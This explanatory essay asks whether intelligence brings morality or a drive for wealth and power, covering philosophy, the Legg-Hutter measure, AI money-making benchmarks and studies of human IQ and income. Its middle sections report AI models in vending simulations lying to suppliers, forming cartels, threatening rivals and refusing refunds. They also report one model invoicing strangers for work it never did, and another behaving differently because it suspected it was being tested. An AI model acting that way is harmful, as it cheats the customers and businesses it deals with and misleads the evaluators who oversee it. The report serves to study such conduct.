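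Nobody has ever reasoned in such conditions, so existing disagreements don't refute Parfit. Armstrong notes that great scientists have had very different characters. He calls Darwin very humanitarian and Newton vindictive, and his examples of evil behaviour include Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who became a terrorist. The list is some evidence against a simple link between intelligence and goodness, but it is short and Armstrong chose the names. Parfit's claim is very hard to test. If his supporters treated every remaining disagreement as a sign of distortion, no disagreement could count against it.

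### Knowing what is right without caring

Suppose that highly intelligent reasoners would all reach the same moral beliefs. They might still have different final goals, because an agent may believe that something is wrong and do it anyway. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines an argument by Häggström that would close this gap. It has three premises:

- There are objective moral truths.
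- A sufficiently intelligent agent could know them.
- Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view that philosophers call internalism.

Together these premises seem to imply that a superintelligent agent would be motivated to act morally. None of them is a fringe view. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. They were more evenly split on internalism, with 41% favouring it and 45% favouring externalism, which holds that people can make moral judgements without being motivated to act on them.

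Dung argues that internalism can't do the work this argument requires of it. Philosophers have long discussed the amoralist, someone who understands moral theory very well and isn't moved by it at all. Such a person might even be a professor of ethics. Strong internalists don't deny that this professor could exist. They deny that the professor's statements about right and wrong express real moral judgements. The same goes for an AI that writes excellent ethics papers and then turns people into paperclips:

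| View | When moral judgement motivates | What it implies about this AI |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | Not always | It may know that killing is wrong and not care |
| Conditional internalism | When the judge is, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational | It may know that killing is wrong but not meet the condition |
| Strong internalism | Always | If it has no motive to spare people, it isn't really judging that killing is wrong |

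None of these views rules out the AI. They differ in how they describe what is going on inside it, but the harm to its victims would be the same under any of these descriptions.

A strong internalist could reply that an AI that can't make real moral judgements lacks some knowledge, and so isn't fully intelligent. This may be true in the wide sense of intelligence, which includes judging which goals are worth having. But lacking that knowledge needn't make the AI worse at predicting what people will do or at building factories. It would still know which acts people call wrong, how they argue about those acts and how they would react to them.

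Dung also considers a claim that is harder to dismiss. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally important facts may have a common root, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If so, an AI might not easily become highly intelligent without acquiring moral abilities too. Dung answers that the AI could reason well about morality and still not want to act on its conclusions. This shows that a highly intelligent AI could be indifferent to morality, but Railton's claim is about what is likely. If the same training usually produced both moral abilities and the motive to act morally, such AIs might be rare.

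Moral agents might also gather resources and influence, since curing diseases takes money. But they would want these things as means, and would have reasons to limit how they got them.

### Negarestani's answer to Land

Land, who treats intelligence as its own end, would see this talk of morality as an attempt to hold it back. In a polemic against Land, which Triple Ampersand published in December 2025, Reza Negarestani also answers Land's prediction that self-improving intelligences will out-compete the rest. He argues that even if they did, winning wouldn't be a justification. For example, a textbook full of mistakes would still be wrong if it outsold an accurate one.

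Negarestani also accuses Land of confusing what survives with what selection favoured. In a standard philosophical example, selection favoured hearts because they pump blood, and the thumping sound they make survived as a side effect. Similarly, if the winners of some future competition were highly intelligent, that alone wouldn't show that they had won because of their intelligence, let alone that intelligence was the purpose of the competition.

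In one argument, Land calls a powerful machine intelligence Pythia, after the priestess of the oracle at Delphi. He says that if everything we want leads through Pythia, then "what we really want is Pythia". Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but that doesn't mean oxygen is what he really wants. If people could get what they wanted only through some machine, they might reasonably look for a way to get it without the machine.

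Negarestani defends answerability to reasons in place of intelligence as its own end. He wants whatever claims authority over people to stay open to question and correction, though he doesn't ask anyone to explain everything in advance. Land's supporters say that only time will tell which intelligence is superior. Negarestani points out that anyone who says this to a critic is already offering a reason, and so is taking part in the practice they dismiss.

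This is a good answer to the idea that people ought to welcome whatever wins, but a weak answer to the prediction that something ruthless will win. Negarestani writes that "Intelligence that cannot be rendered intelligible is not intelligence", but a system that ignored every objection could take over the world whether or not it deserved to be called intelligent.

Being answerable to objections also doesn't give an agent an ultimate goal, since two agents could answer each other's objections and still want different things. But it does rule out treating any goal as beyond question, whether that goal is making paperclips or Land's goal of more intelligence. A paperclip maker that accepted corrections about wire but never about its goal of making paperclips would be reasoning only in part.

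Negarestani doesn't limit this kind of reasoning to humans. He thinks anything that can bind itself by norms could earn the standing people now have, and that using it as a tool would then be wrong. A machine that couldn't bind itself by norms would have no right to rule, however capable it was.

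## Does getting rich or gaining control show intelligence?

Negarestani argued that winning doesn't justify the winner, but winning could still be a sign of intelligence. Many people assume as much about those who build fortunes or rise to power, and there is a serious argument for it:

1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many kinds of situation.
2. Money and control help with most goals.
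3. An intelligent agent will therefore be good at getting money and control when it has a use for them.
4. So the more an agent gains, the more intelligent it must be.

In this argument, wealth and control would be outward signs of intelligence, as a fever is a sign of infection, and nobody has to want them for their own sake. The psychologist Anne Anastasi's definition of intelligence comes close to this idea. Legg and Hutter quote her as defining it as the combination of abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture", and they describe her definition as centred on success, like theirs.

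The first three steps are plausible. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because what an agent gains also depends on where it starts, what it wants, what it refuses to do and how lucky it is. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence helps separate these factors.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter give each agent a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ)

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's "universal intelligence".
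- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule. It takes everything the agent has observed, received and done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
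- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI weights its hypotheses in the same way.

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time. Another game could pay for wrong guesses instead, and a player who always guessed two heads would then win three times out of four. Their formula includes both games and gives neither kind of reward special status. An agent scores well by working out which game it is in.

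The same applies to wealth. Suppose there are only two environments. One rewards an agent for ending the day with as many coins as possible, and the other rewards it for giving them all away. The first has a weight of 1, and the second has a weight of 0.5 because its program is one bit longer. A compulsive hoarder gets a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while an adaptable agent gets 0.8 in both. The hoarder therefore scores 1, and the adaptable agent scores 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The adaptable agent is more intelligent by this measure, even though the hoarder ends every day richer.

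The formula also does not count what an agent owns as part of its intelligence. A bank balance, an army or a throne belongs to the environment, μ, not to the rule for choosing actions, π. An heir and a beggar who would make the same choices in every situation therefore get the same score. This helps distinguish intelligence, the ability to reach goals across many situations, from the similar-sounding idea of power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. A chess beginner with two extra queens has more power on the board than a grandmaster and will probably win, but is still the weaker player.

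A defender of the original argument could accept all this and measure gains instead of holdings. If two players start from equal positions in many different games, the stronger one will usually end up with more pieces. This is a reasonable reply, but it requires equal starts, many games and players who are trying to win, and comparisons of people's fortunes rarely meet all three conditions.

The choice of weights is more controversial. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of simplicity to justify their weights. Other weights can change the ranking. If the environment that rewards generosity counted only a tenth as much as the other, the adaptable agent would score 0.88 and the hoarder would beat it. Someone convinced that life mostly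 rewards accumulation could choose weights like these, but the hoarder's high score would then depend on that choice.

Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore estimates it by testing agents in a random sample of environments. A test of business skill is easier to run but covers much less, because it uses just one kind of environment. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue, the computer that beat him, would be useless without human help.

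### Making money as a test

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A person could open the bank account, approve some of the steps and sign the contracts, but the AI would have to design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate and run the marketing. Suleyman thought an AI might be capable of this in as little as two years.

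He writes that the test is meant to show whether a machine can have a meaningful effect on the world, not whether it is "intelligent as such". He expected the same skills to help AI systems run infrastructure, win elections and even take enemy territory, so he treated making money as a sample of a much broader ability.

An AI could pass this test by luck alone. Suppose 1,000 AIs each spend their $100,000 on a novelty product that has a 10% chance of selling for $1 million and is otherwise worthless. Their expected return equals what they paid, so the purchase shows no skill, but about 100 of them will pass.

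Money has also appeared in a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025, the two companies announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI.

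A profit threshold makes some sense in a contract, because both sides can check it. It gives strange results as a test of intelligence. A system that cured most diseases for free would not qualify, while a much less capable one with a monopoly might.

### A year in the vending business

Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, has developed a more controlled test called *Vending-Bench 2*. An AI model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco, and has a year to make as much money as it can. The model looks for suppliers, orders goods by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers try to cheat, good ones may go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

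The machine costs $2 a day, and the business closes if the model misses this payment more than ten days in a row. A full year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end, usually averaged over five or six runs.

This design avoids several problems with judging people by their fortunes. Every model starts with the same amount, and averaging over several runs reduces the effect of luck. The models are also told exactly what counts. Legg and Hutter note that when researchers test animals with rewards, they can't easily separate an animal's skill at a task from its success in working out what the task is.

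The best scores rose quickly during 2026. In February, the news site Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from the AI company Anthropic, had beaten models from OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.6 averaged $8,018, Opus 4.7 later averaged $10,937, and Opus 5, released in July, averaged $11,182. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. Andon calculated that figure rather than observing people play, but it suggests that the best models were earning only about a quarter of what was possible.

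Some of the differences between models may be luck. The averages for Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 differ by only $245, but Andon gives a margin of plus or minus $2,094 for Opus 5 and $1,181 for Opus 4.7. Rankings can also change with the setting. xAI's Grok 4.7 made about $1,300 more than Claude Opus 5.5 when each model ran alone, but Opus 5.5 finished $164 ahead when they ran competing machines at the same location.

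### Cartels and invented prices

*AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) quotes Andon calling Opus 5 "the best AI capitalist we've tested" and warning that it lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals and refuses refunds. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 identified price fixing as a possible violation of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with competitors.

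Other models behaved badly too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals but soon sold below it.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported on three newer models. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times, but it still lied to suppliers. In one email, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. In another run, it told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00 for a soda when it was paying $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price.

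Andon counted a false statement as a lie only if the model still had the true figure in front of it, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. The scores and conduct that Andon reported were as follows:

| Model | Average balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
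| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Lied, joined cartels and refused refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Gave suppliers accurate prices |

The most successful model in this table was honest, so dishonesty can't be the main reason for high scores. Six models are too few to show much more than that, especially since they differ in many other ways.

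### What scruples cost

A model that refuses to cheat has fewer ways to make money, so it can score lower without being any less able. Suppose two equally skilled models can buy sodas for $1.35 each by bargaining honestly or $1.00 each by lying. If one bargains honestly and the other lies, the honest one pays $350 more for every thousand sodas. Someone who saw only their bank balances might wrongly conclude that the honest model was worse at business.

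Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) seems at first to be a real example. Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and Andon found none of the other deception or power-seeking it had seen in recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than those models.

But Andon attributes the low earnings mostly to poor management, not honesty. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It accepted prices about twice as high, often left its machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run. It did better when Andon had it reason less, perhaps because long reasoning filled its memory and forced it to discard details.

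Novak reports that Anthropic had removed training that focused on business skills and on dealing with hostile agents, and that Andon believed this training had also encouraged dishonesty. If so, removing it could have made the model both more honest and worse at business, even if honesty itself barely hurt its performance.

Refunds give a rough idea of how much money a model loses by acting on one scruple. TechRepublic reports that over six competitive games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 in total, while GPT-5.6 Sol refunded $655 and still won. GPT-5.6 Sol's refunds came to about $109 a game, which is small compared with the $9,619 it averaged when it ran alone.

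The simulation may also make cheating look more profitable than it is. Models could report problems to management, but they always got the same automatic reply and nothing happened. In real markets, a cheat may lose customers, pay fines or go to prison, so honesty can be part of a good business strategy. Honesty is certain to lose an agent money only when cheating is sure to profit, and an agent with strong scruples would refuse to cheat even then.

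An agent's beliefs can lower its score too. In November 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had come twelfth in Andon's vending machine simulation. Fable suspected that it was being tested and remembered details from a paper about the test. It thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions. It was partly right, since Andon had built such problems into the simulation. But it ordered so cautiously that it missed out on wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Knowing more about its situation doesn't seem to have helped it make more money.

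### Real money

Tests with real businesses have gone worse. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an earlier Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic said the model came close to success but failed in curious ways. Futurism reports that in a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, Claude started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

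Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a harsher test, in which seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. If the strangers had paid them, ranking the models only by bank balance would have put Qwen 3.8 far ahead because of fraud.

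In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* let models choose and run their own businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports the results. Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business, and all 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
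| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away a man who wanted to buy something. Fable, which had come twelfth in the simulation, made 11 of the 12 sales but spent more on advertising than it earned. An agent that left all its money in the bank would have beaten all three. Leaving it there was probably the right decision for anyone who cared only about profit over 77 hours, but something with no intelligence could have achieved the same result.

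The ranking might look different after a year. Legg and Hutter illustrate a similar problem with two imaginary agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn. The other spends 80 turns exploring, earning 0.2 per turn, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns, the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the first has about 900 and the second has 936. Three days isn't long enough to tell whether Fable's advertising was a similar investment or a waste of money.

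### Fortunes outside the laboratory

Vending-Bench starts every model with $500, but people start with very different amounts. An investor who earns 2% a year on $10 million gains $200,000, while one who earns 50% on $10,000 gains only $5,000. Comparing percentage returns removes only part of this advantage, because rich people can also buy in bulk, wait for better prices and survive bad years. Someone with little capital has to place small orders, as Fable chose to, and pays more for each item.

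Inferring intelligence from control is just as hard. For example, a monarch may have inherited a country, and a newborn baby controls when its parents sleep. Even someone who rose to power from nothing may have been the lucky one among thousands who tried equally risky routes, like the AIs that bought the novelty product.

People also differ in how much they want wealth or power. In Aristotle's story, Thales could have stayed poor all his life and been just as able to predict a good olive harvest. So a fortune is usually stronger evidence of ability than the lack of one is evidence against it.

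Suppose a group has 100 people who are skilled at business and 100 who aren't. Only half of the skilled people try to get rich, and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, so about 25 become rich. All of the unskilled people try, and each has a 5% chance, so about 5 become rich. A rich person from this group therefore has a 25/30, or 83%, chance of being skilled. Someone who isn't rich still has a 75/170, or 44%, chance, only slightly less than the 50% for the whole group.

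These figures depend on how many unskilled people get rich by luck. If 20% of both the skilled and the unskilled inherited fortunes before anyone tried to get rich, a rich person's chance of being skilled would fall to about 62%.

### Told to make money

Andon told every model that its main goal was to maximise its bank balance, so a high score can't show that the model wanted money for its own sake. A model that cared only about following instructions would have tried just as hard, and so would one that wanted a good review from Andon. The cartels and threats don't show this either. Andon describes recent Claude models using their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices as part of trying to win the test.

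Models can behave similarly for different reasons, and their bank balances wouldn't reveal the difference. When Opus 4.8 declined to do something unethical, Andon thought the reason was usually fear of the consequences. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude on the grounds that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

A better test of what a model wants would change the instructions, for example by having Andon tell the models to break even and serve as many customers as possible. If a model still built up cash it had no use for, that would be some evidence that it wants money. If it lowered its prices and spent the surplus on stock, its earlier pursuit of profit probably came from the instructions.

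### When success becomes the definition

If we define "intelligent" as "successful at gaining wealth or control", then wealth shows intelligence by definition, but we would learn nothing new about rich people by calling them intelligent. Lottery winners would become intelligent by winning, and people who gave away their fortunes would become unintelligent by doing so. We also couldn't explain how someone got rich by saying that she was intelligent, because that would only repeat that she got rich.

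The psychologist Edwin Boring's famous definition of intelligence as what intelligence tests measure has a similar problem. Legg and Hutter think the definition is less facetious than it looks. If intelligence is a general ability that affects performance at many tasks, the abstract problems in a good test may be the most concrete way to describe it. But it is an empirical finding that success at one task goes along with success at others, and it could have turned out to be false.

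The same answer can defend part of the argument from wealth. Legg and Hutter also define intelligence by success, so their intelligent agents tend, by definition, to get whatever reward someone sets. The definition doesn't guarantee that agents who do well in business also do well elsewhere, but researchers can test whether they do. Opus 4.8, for example, also did worse on a separate Andon test called Blueprint-Bench 2, which suggests that weak business skill wasn't the only reason for its low balance.

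Even if profit and general ability were strongly linked, that would not show what intelligent agents want. A company might find that skill at crossword puzzles was the best predictor of success in any job. This would help it recruit people, but it would not show that solving crosswords was its best employees' main goal in life.

### What money tests measure well

Money tests are good at measuring whether an agent can do many different things well for a long time. Running a vending business requires planning, bargaining, record-keeping, pricing and some caution with strangers, and a failure in any of these can ruin the rest. A model that could describe an excellent business plan but forgot to restock the machine would soon lose sales. According to Andon, the best models kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and were good at finding low prices.

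The score is also easy to check and hard to achieve just by sounding impressive. It has no obvious maximum, so it can distinguish between models that would all get nearly full marks in an exam. These advantages matter to a company choosing an AI system to run part of its business, though it should look at costs too. In Andon's simulation, GPT-6 Sol earned 93% as much as GPT-6 Astra, but a year of its work cost $104 in computing fees, compared with $810 for Astra.

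Andon's records of emails and reasoning may be more useful than the balances. They show how a model makes money when nobody stops it, which a company would want to know before giving the model access to customers and a bank account.

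## Do more intelligent people and animals seek more wealth and dominance?

Andon Labs told its models to make money, but people decide for themselves how much money they want. If more intelligent people are richer or have higher rank, intelligence may have helped them get there, or it may have made them want to. Most large studies record what people earned or achieved, so they are better evidence of whether intelligence helps than of what intelligent people want.

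### Test scores and income

*Intelligence and socioeconomic success* (Strenze, 2015) includes a 2007 meta-analysis of studies from Western countries. Each study tested people's intelligence, usually when they were young, and recorded their success later. Across 31 samples with 58,758 people, the average correlation between intelligence and income was 0.20, after a correction for errors in measuring both. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.) In the best studies, which tested people before age 19 and recorded their income after age 29, the average correlation was 0.23.

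On the usual bell-curve assumptions, a correlation of 0.20 means that about 56 of every 100 people with above-average scores also have above-average incomes, compared with 50 if scores and incomes were unrelated.

Strenze also collected other researchers' meta-analyses, which cover many kinds of success:

| Outcome | Correlation with intelligence |
|---|---|
| Level of education | 0.56 |
| Status of occupation | 0.43 |
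| Becoming the leader of a group | 0.25 |
| Income | 0.20 |
| Success in negotiation | 0.07 |
| Number of children | −0.11 |

Intelligence seems to help a little with getting money and rank, and much more with getting through school. A person's income correlates about as strongly with their parents' income (0.20) as with their own test score.

Strenze left out studies that covered only college students or one employer's staff, because such groups have a restricted range of scores. In a law firm that hires only people with excellent grades, for example, intelligence may hardly predict who earns most, because the lawyers differ so little in intelligence. If the spread of scores in a group is u times the spread in the whole population, a correlation of r shrinks to

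r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.23 and half the usual spread, r′ is about 0.12. (This assumes that an extra point goes with the same gain in income at every level, and that incomes vary equally around the trend.)

### Family background and genes

A correlation can also be misleading if something else affects both of the things being compared, which is called confounding. For example, rich parents might pay for better schooling and also find their children well-paid jobs.

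Strenze found a correlation of 0.18 between income and an index of parents' social status. Suppose that the same index has a correlation of 0.35 with children's test scores. We can then estimate how strongly scores would predict income among people whose parents had the same status:

(0.20 − 0.18 × 0.35) / (1 − 0.35²) ≈ 0.16

Family background would then account for about a fifth of the original figure. Strenze reports that an earlier review by Bowles, Gintis and Osborne found an average of 0.15 in studies that adjusted for several other factors.

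*Has Cognitive Ability Become More Important for Education and the Labor Market?* compares two groups of Americans at age 29. In the later group, people who scored one standard deviation (15 IQ points) higher earned 34% more, or about 30% more after adjusting for their parents' status. In the earlier group, they earned about 8% more with or without that adjustment. Adjusting for education as well removed the effect of intelligence in the earlier group but not in the later one. However, intelligence may raise income partly through education, so this last adjustment could hide a real effect.

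Comparing brothers is a better way to allow for family background, since they usually grow up in the same home. In *The influence of familial factors*, Hegelund, Flensborg-Madsen and colleagues (2019) studied 364,193 Danish men who had taken an intelligence test for the draft board at about 18. Shared family factors explained an appreciable part of the links between intelligence and success. But after other adjustments, the link between intelligence and income at age 30 was not clearly different when comparing brothers than when comparing men in general. Family wealth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link, though brothers still differ in their genes and experiences.

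*Longitudinal associations between cognitive ability and socioeconomic status are partially genetic* (Kajonius, 2026) used German twins to estimate how much of the link between intelligence at 23 and education or occupation at 27 is due to genes. Identical twins share all their genes, while other twins share about half on average, so a trait that genes strongly affect should be more similar in identical twins. The estimates ranged from 69% to 98%.

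These percentages don't show that intelligence causes success. Kajonius notes that the same genes might affect both intelligence and some other helpful trait. The study also didn't measure income, and many people are still starting their careers at 27.

Twins can influence each other too. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) studied how much of the variation in Americans' earnings came from genes. Genes seemed to affect the part of pay that depends on which firm a person works for, but this apparent effect fell substantially when the researchers left out twins who worked at the same firm.

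### The highest earners

Even if intelligence helps people to earn more, it might not help them to reach the very top. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the wages of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Men with higher wages generally had higher scores, but above about €60,000 a year average scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in the wage ranking.

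The researchers found a weaker version of this pattern for the prestige of men's jobs. According to Linköping University (2023), differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, professors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to cognitive ability. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the results may not apply to women, other countries or other kinds of ability.

The results may not even apply to Finland. In a preliminary draft, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, Terviö (2023) analysed similar military tests and found no plateau. Average scores rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution. They were around the 60th percentile for men at the 80th percentile of earnings, the 68th for men at the 90th, and the 80th for men in the top 1%.

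Terviö can't explain the difference. The Swedish and Finnish records may separate earnings from investment income differently, which would matter most for rich people. Or many of Sweden's future top earners may not have tried hard on the test.

Even in Finland, 71% of the top 1% of earners had scored below the highest of nine bands on the test. The Swedish plateau could mean that luck and family connections determine who earns the most, or that many of the brightest people prefer research to banking. We can't tell which explanation is right from wages and test scores alone.

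### Earning more without owning more

In *Do You Have to be Smart to be Rich?*, Zagorsky (2007) examined how IQ relates to yearly income and accumulated wealth, using a survey that had followed a large group of Americans since 1979. Each extra IQ point was associated with between $234 and $616 more income a year, so a 30-point difference would come to roughly $7,000 to $18,500. But Zagorsky found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth.

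Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007) describes a study of 7,403 people, then mostly in their forties, that compared people in similar circumstances. Among those with IQs above 125, 6% had reached the limit on a credit card and 11% had sometimes missed payments.

Comparing people in similar circumstances could hide some of the benefits of intelligence. If a high IQ helps someone get a better job, and the job makes them rich, comparing people with equally good jobs would miss this benefit.

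Still, Zagorsky's suggestion that more intelligent people save less is weak evidence that they don't want wealth for its own sake. If intelligence made people want that, we would expect more intelligent people to save more of what they earn, as Ben does. But they may save less because their jobs are secure and well paid, so they need less money in reserve, and some may be paying off a long education.

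### Wanting to lead

The Finnish army also gave conscripts a personality test of 218 yes-or-no questions, which scored them on eight traits, including self-confidence and motivation to lead. Terviö combined these scores into a single number, weighting the traits by how well they predicted later earnings. This number had a correlation of 0.41 with the cognitive score. Brighter conscripts may therefore have been keener to lead, but the combined number doesn't show which traits were responsible for the correlation. Because of the weighting, it also partly measures whatever helps people to earn.

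Psychologists use the term "power motive" for enjoying influencing other people and disliking being influenced by them. *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* traces the idea to the psychologist David McClelland. *Up to You and up to Them* treats motivation to lead as a rough measure of this motive, and cites a meta-analysis that found motivation to lead reliably predicted who became a leader. Strenze's correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and becoming a leader could therefore arise because intelligent people are better at leading, more eager to lead, or both.

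People who want power may also want it as a means to other things. *Cheating at the Top* found that people with dominant personalities were more likely to be dishonest for personal gain. It suggests that they may seek power mainly for the resources and freedom from constraints it brings, rather than for its own sake.

Choice of career is another possible clue. *More than general intelligence* reports that people in different occupations differ in general intelligence and in more specific abilities. Engineers, doctors and computer scientists scored high on mathematical and verbal ability, while lawyers and religious workers scored low on technical ability. But people's jobs depend on who will hire them as well as on what they want, and two people can do the same job for different reasons. For example, a surgeon may mainly want a large house or mainly want her patients to live.

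### Cooperation in repeated games

*Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2019) tested groups that differed in intelligence but were otherwise very similar. Players faced each other repeatedly in games where both could profit by cooperating. In the long run, the more intelligent groups cooperated much more. If intelligence made people want to dominate, we might expect intelligent people to exploit one another instead.

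This doesn't require them to be kinder. Imagine a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or betray, with these payoffs to the first player:

| First player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| Betray | $5 | $1 |

In a single round, betrayal pays more whatever the partner does. But suppose there is always a 3/4 chance of another round, so a game lasts four rounds on average, and the partner cooperates until betrayed and then always betrays. Cooperating throughout earns an average of 4 × $3 = $12. Betraying from the start earns $5 in the first round and $1 in each later round, for an average of $5 + 3 × $1 = $8. A player who wants only money should therefore cooperate, but has to think beyond the first round to see why.

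The result may therefore show that intelligent people are better at recognising when cooperation benefits them. They may cooperate less under other conditions. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the kind of game in the table, about each other's intelligence. This reduced cooperation because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less.

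They also used a game called the Battle of the Sexes, which is like two friends choosing between a concert and a film. Each has a different favourite, but both would rather go together than separately. When the difference between the payoffs was small, more intelligent players tried to force their preferred outcome, and the pairs coordinated less well. Among equally intelligent players, what they knew about their partners therefore affected whether they cooperated or tried to get their own way.

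### Apes, elephants, octopuses and ravens

Animals widely regarded as intelligent differ greatly in how they treat rank:

| Animal | Social life | Rank and aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Communities of both sexes | Males form alliances to gain rank, and sometimes kill members of other communities |
| Bonobo | Communities of both sexes | Females often outrank males, and neighbouring communities often mix peacefully |
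| Orangutan | Largely solitary | Males sometimes fight over females, but females don't seek dominance |
| Asian elephant | Females live in close groups, males in looser ones | Males often fight for dominance, but females have no clear hierarchy |
| Octopus | Mostly solitary | Individuals may fight, but most have no lasting group in which to hold a rank |
| Raven | Young birds gather in flocks, and adult pairs defend territories | Birds in flocks compete for rank and form alliances |

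Chimpanzees and bonobos are close relatives with similar abilities, so a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain why their societies are so different. An animal also doesn't need much intelligence to care about rank. Hens peck each other to establish rank, which is where the phrase "pecking order" comes from, and some wasps fight over which of them will lay eggs.

Social life explains the table better than intelligence does. An animal that lives alone has nobody to dominate, while one that must share both food and mates with the same companions every day may gain a lot from outranking them. But social life isn't a complete explanation, since female elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy.

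Within a species, cleverer animals could rank higher or lower. A clever animal might be better at choosing allies and avoiding fights it would lose. But a low-ranking animal that can't get to the best food has more need to solve problems, because it must find other ways to eat.

Rank can also distort tests of ability. Suppose a group of monkeys learns to find food in boxes of a certain colour. A low-ranking monkey might choose the right box when it is alone, but hold back when dominant monkeys are present and might attack it. Anyone who watched the monkeys only as a group could wrongly conclude that the dominant ones were more intelligent.

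### Horns and the wish to fight

The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), thinks people fear power-hungry machines because they project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else.

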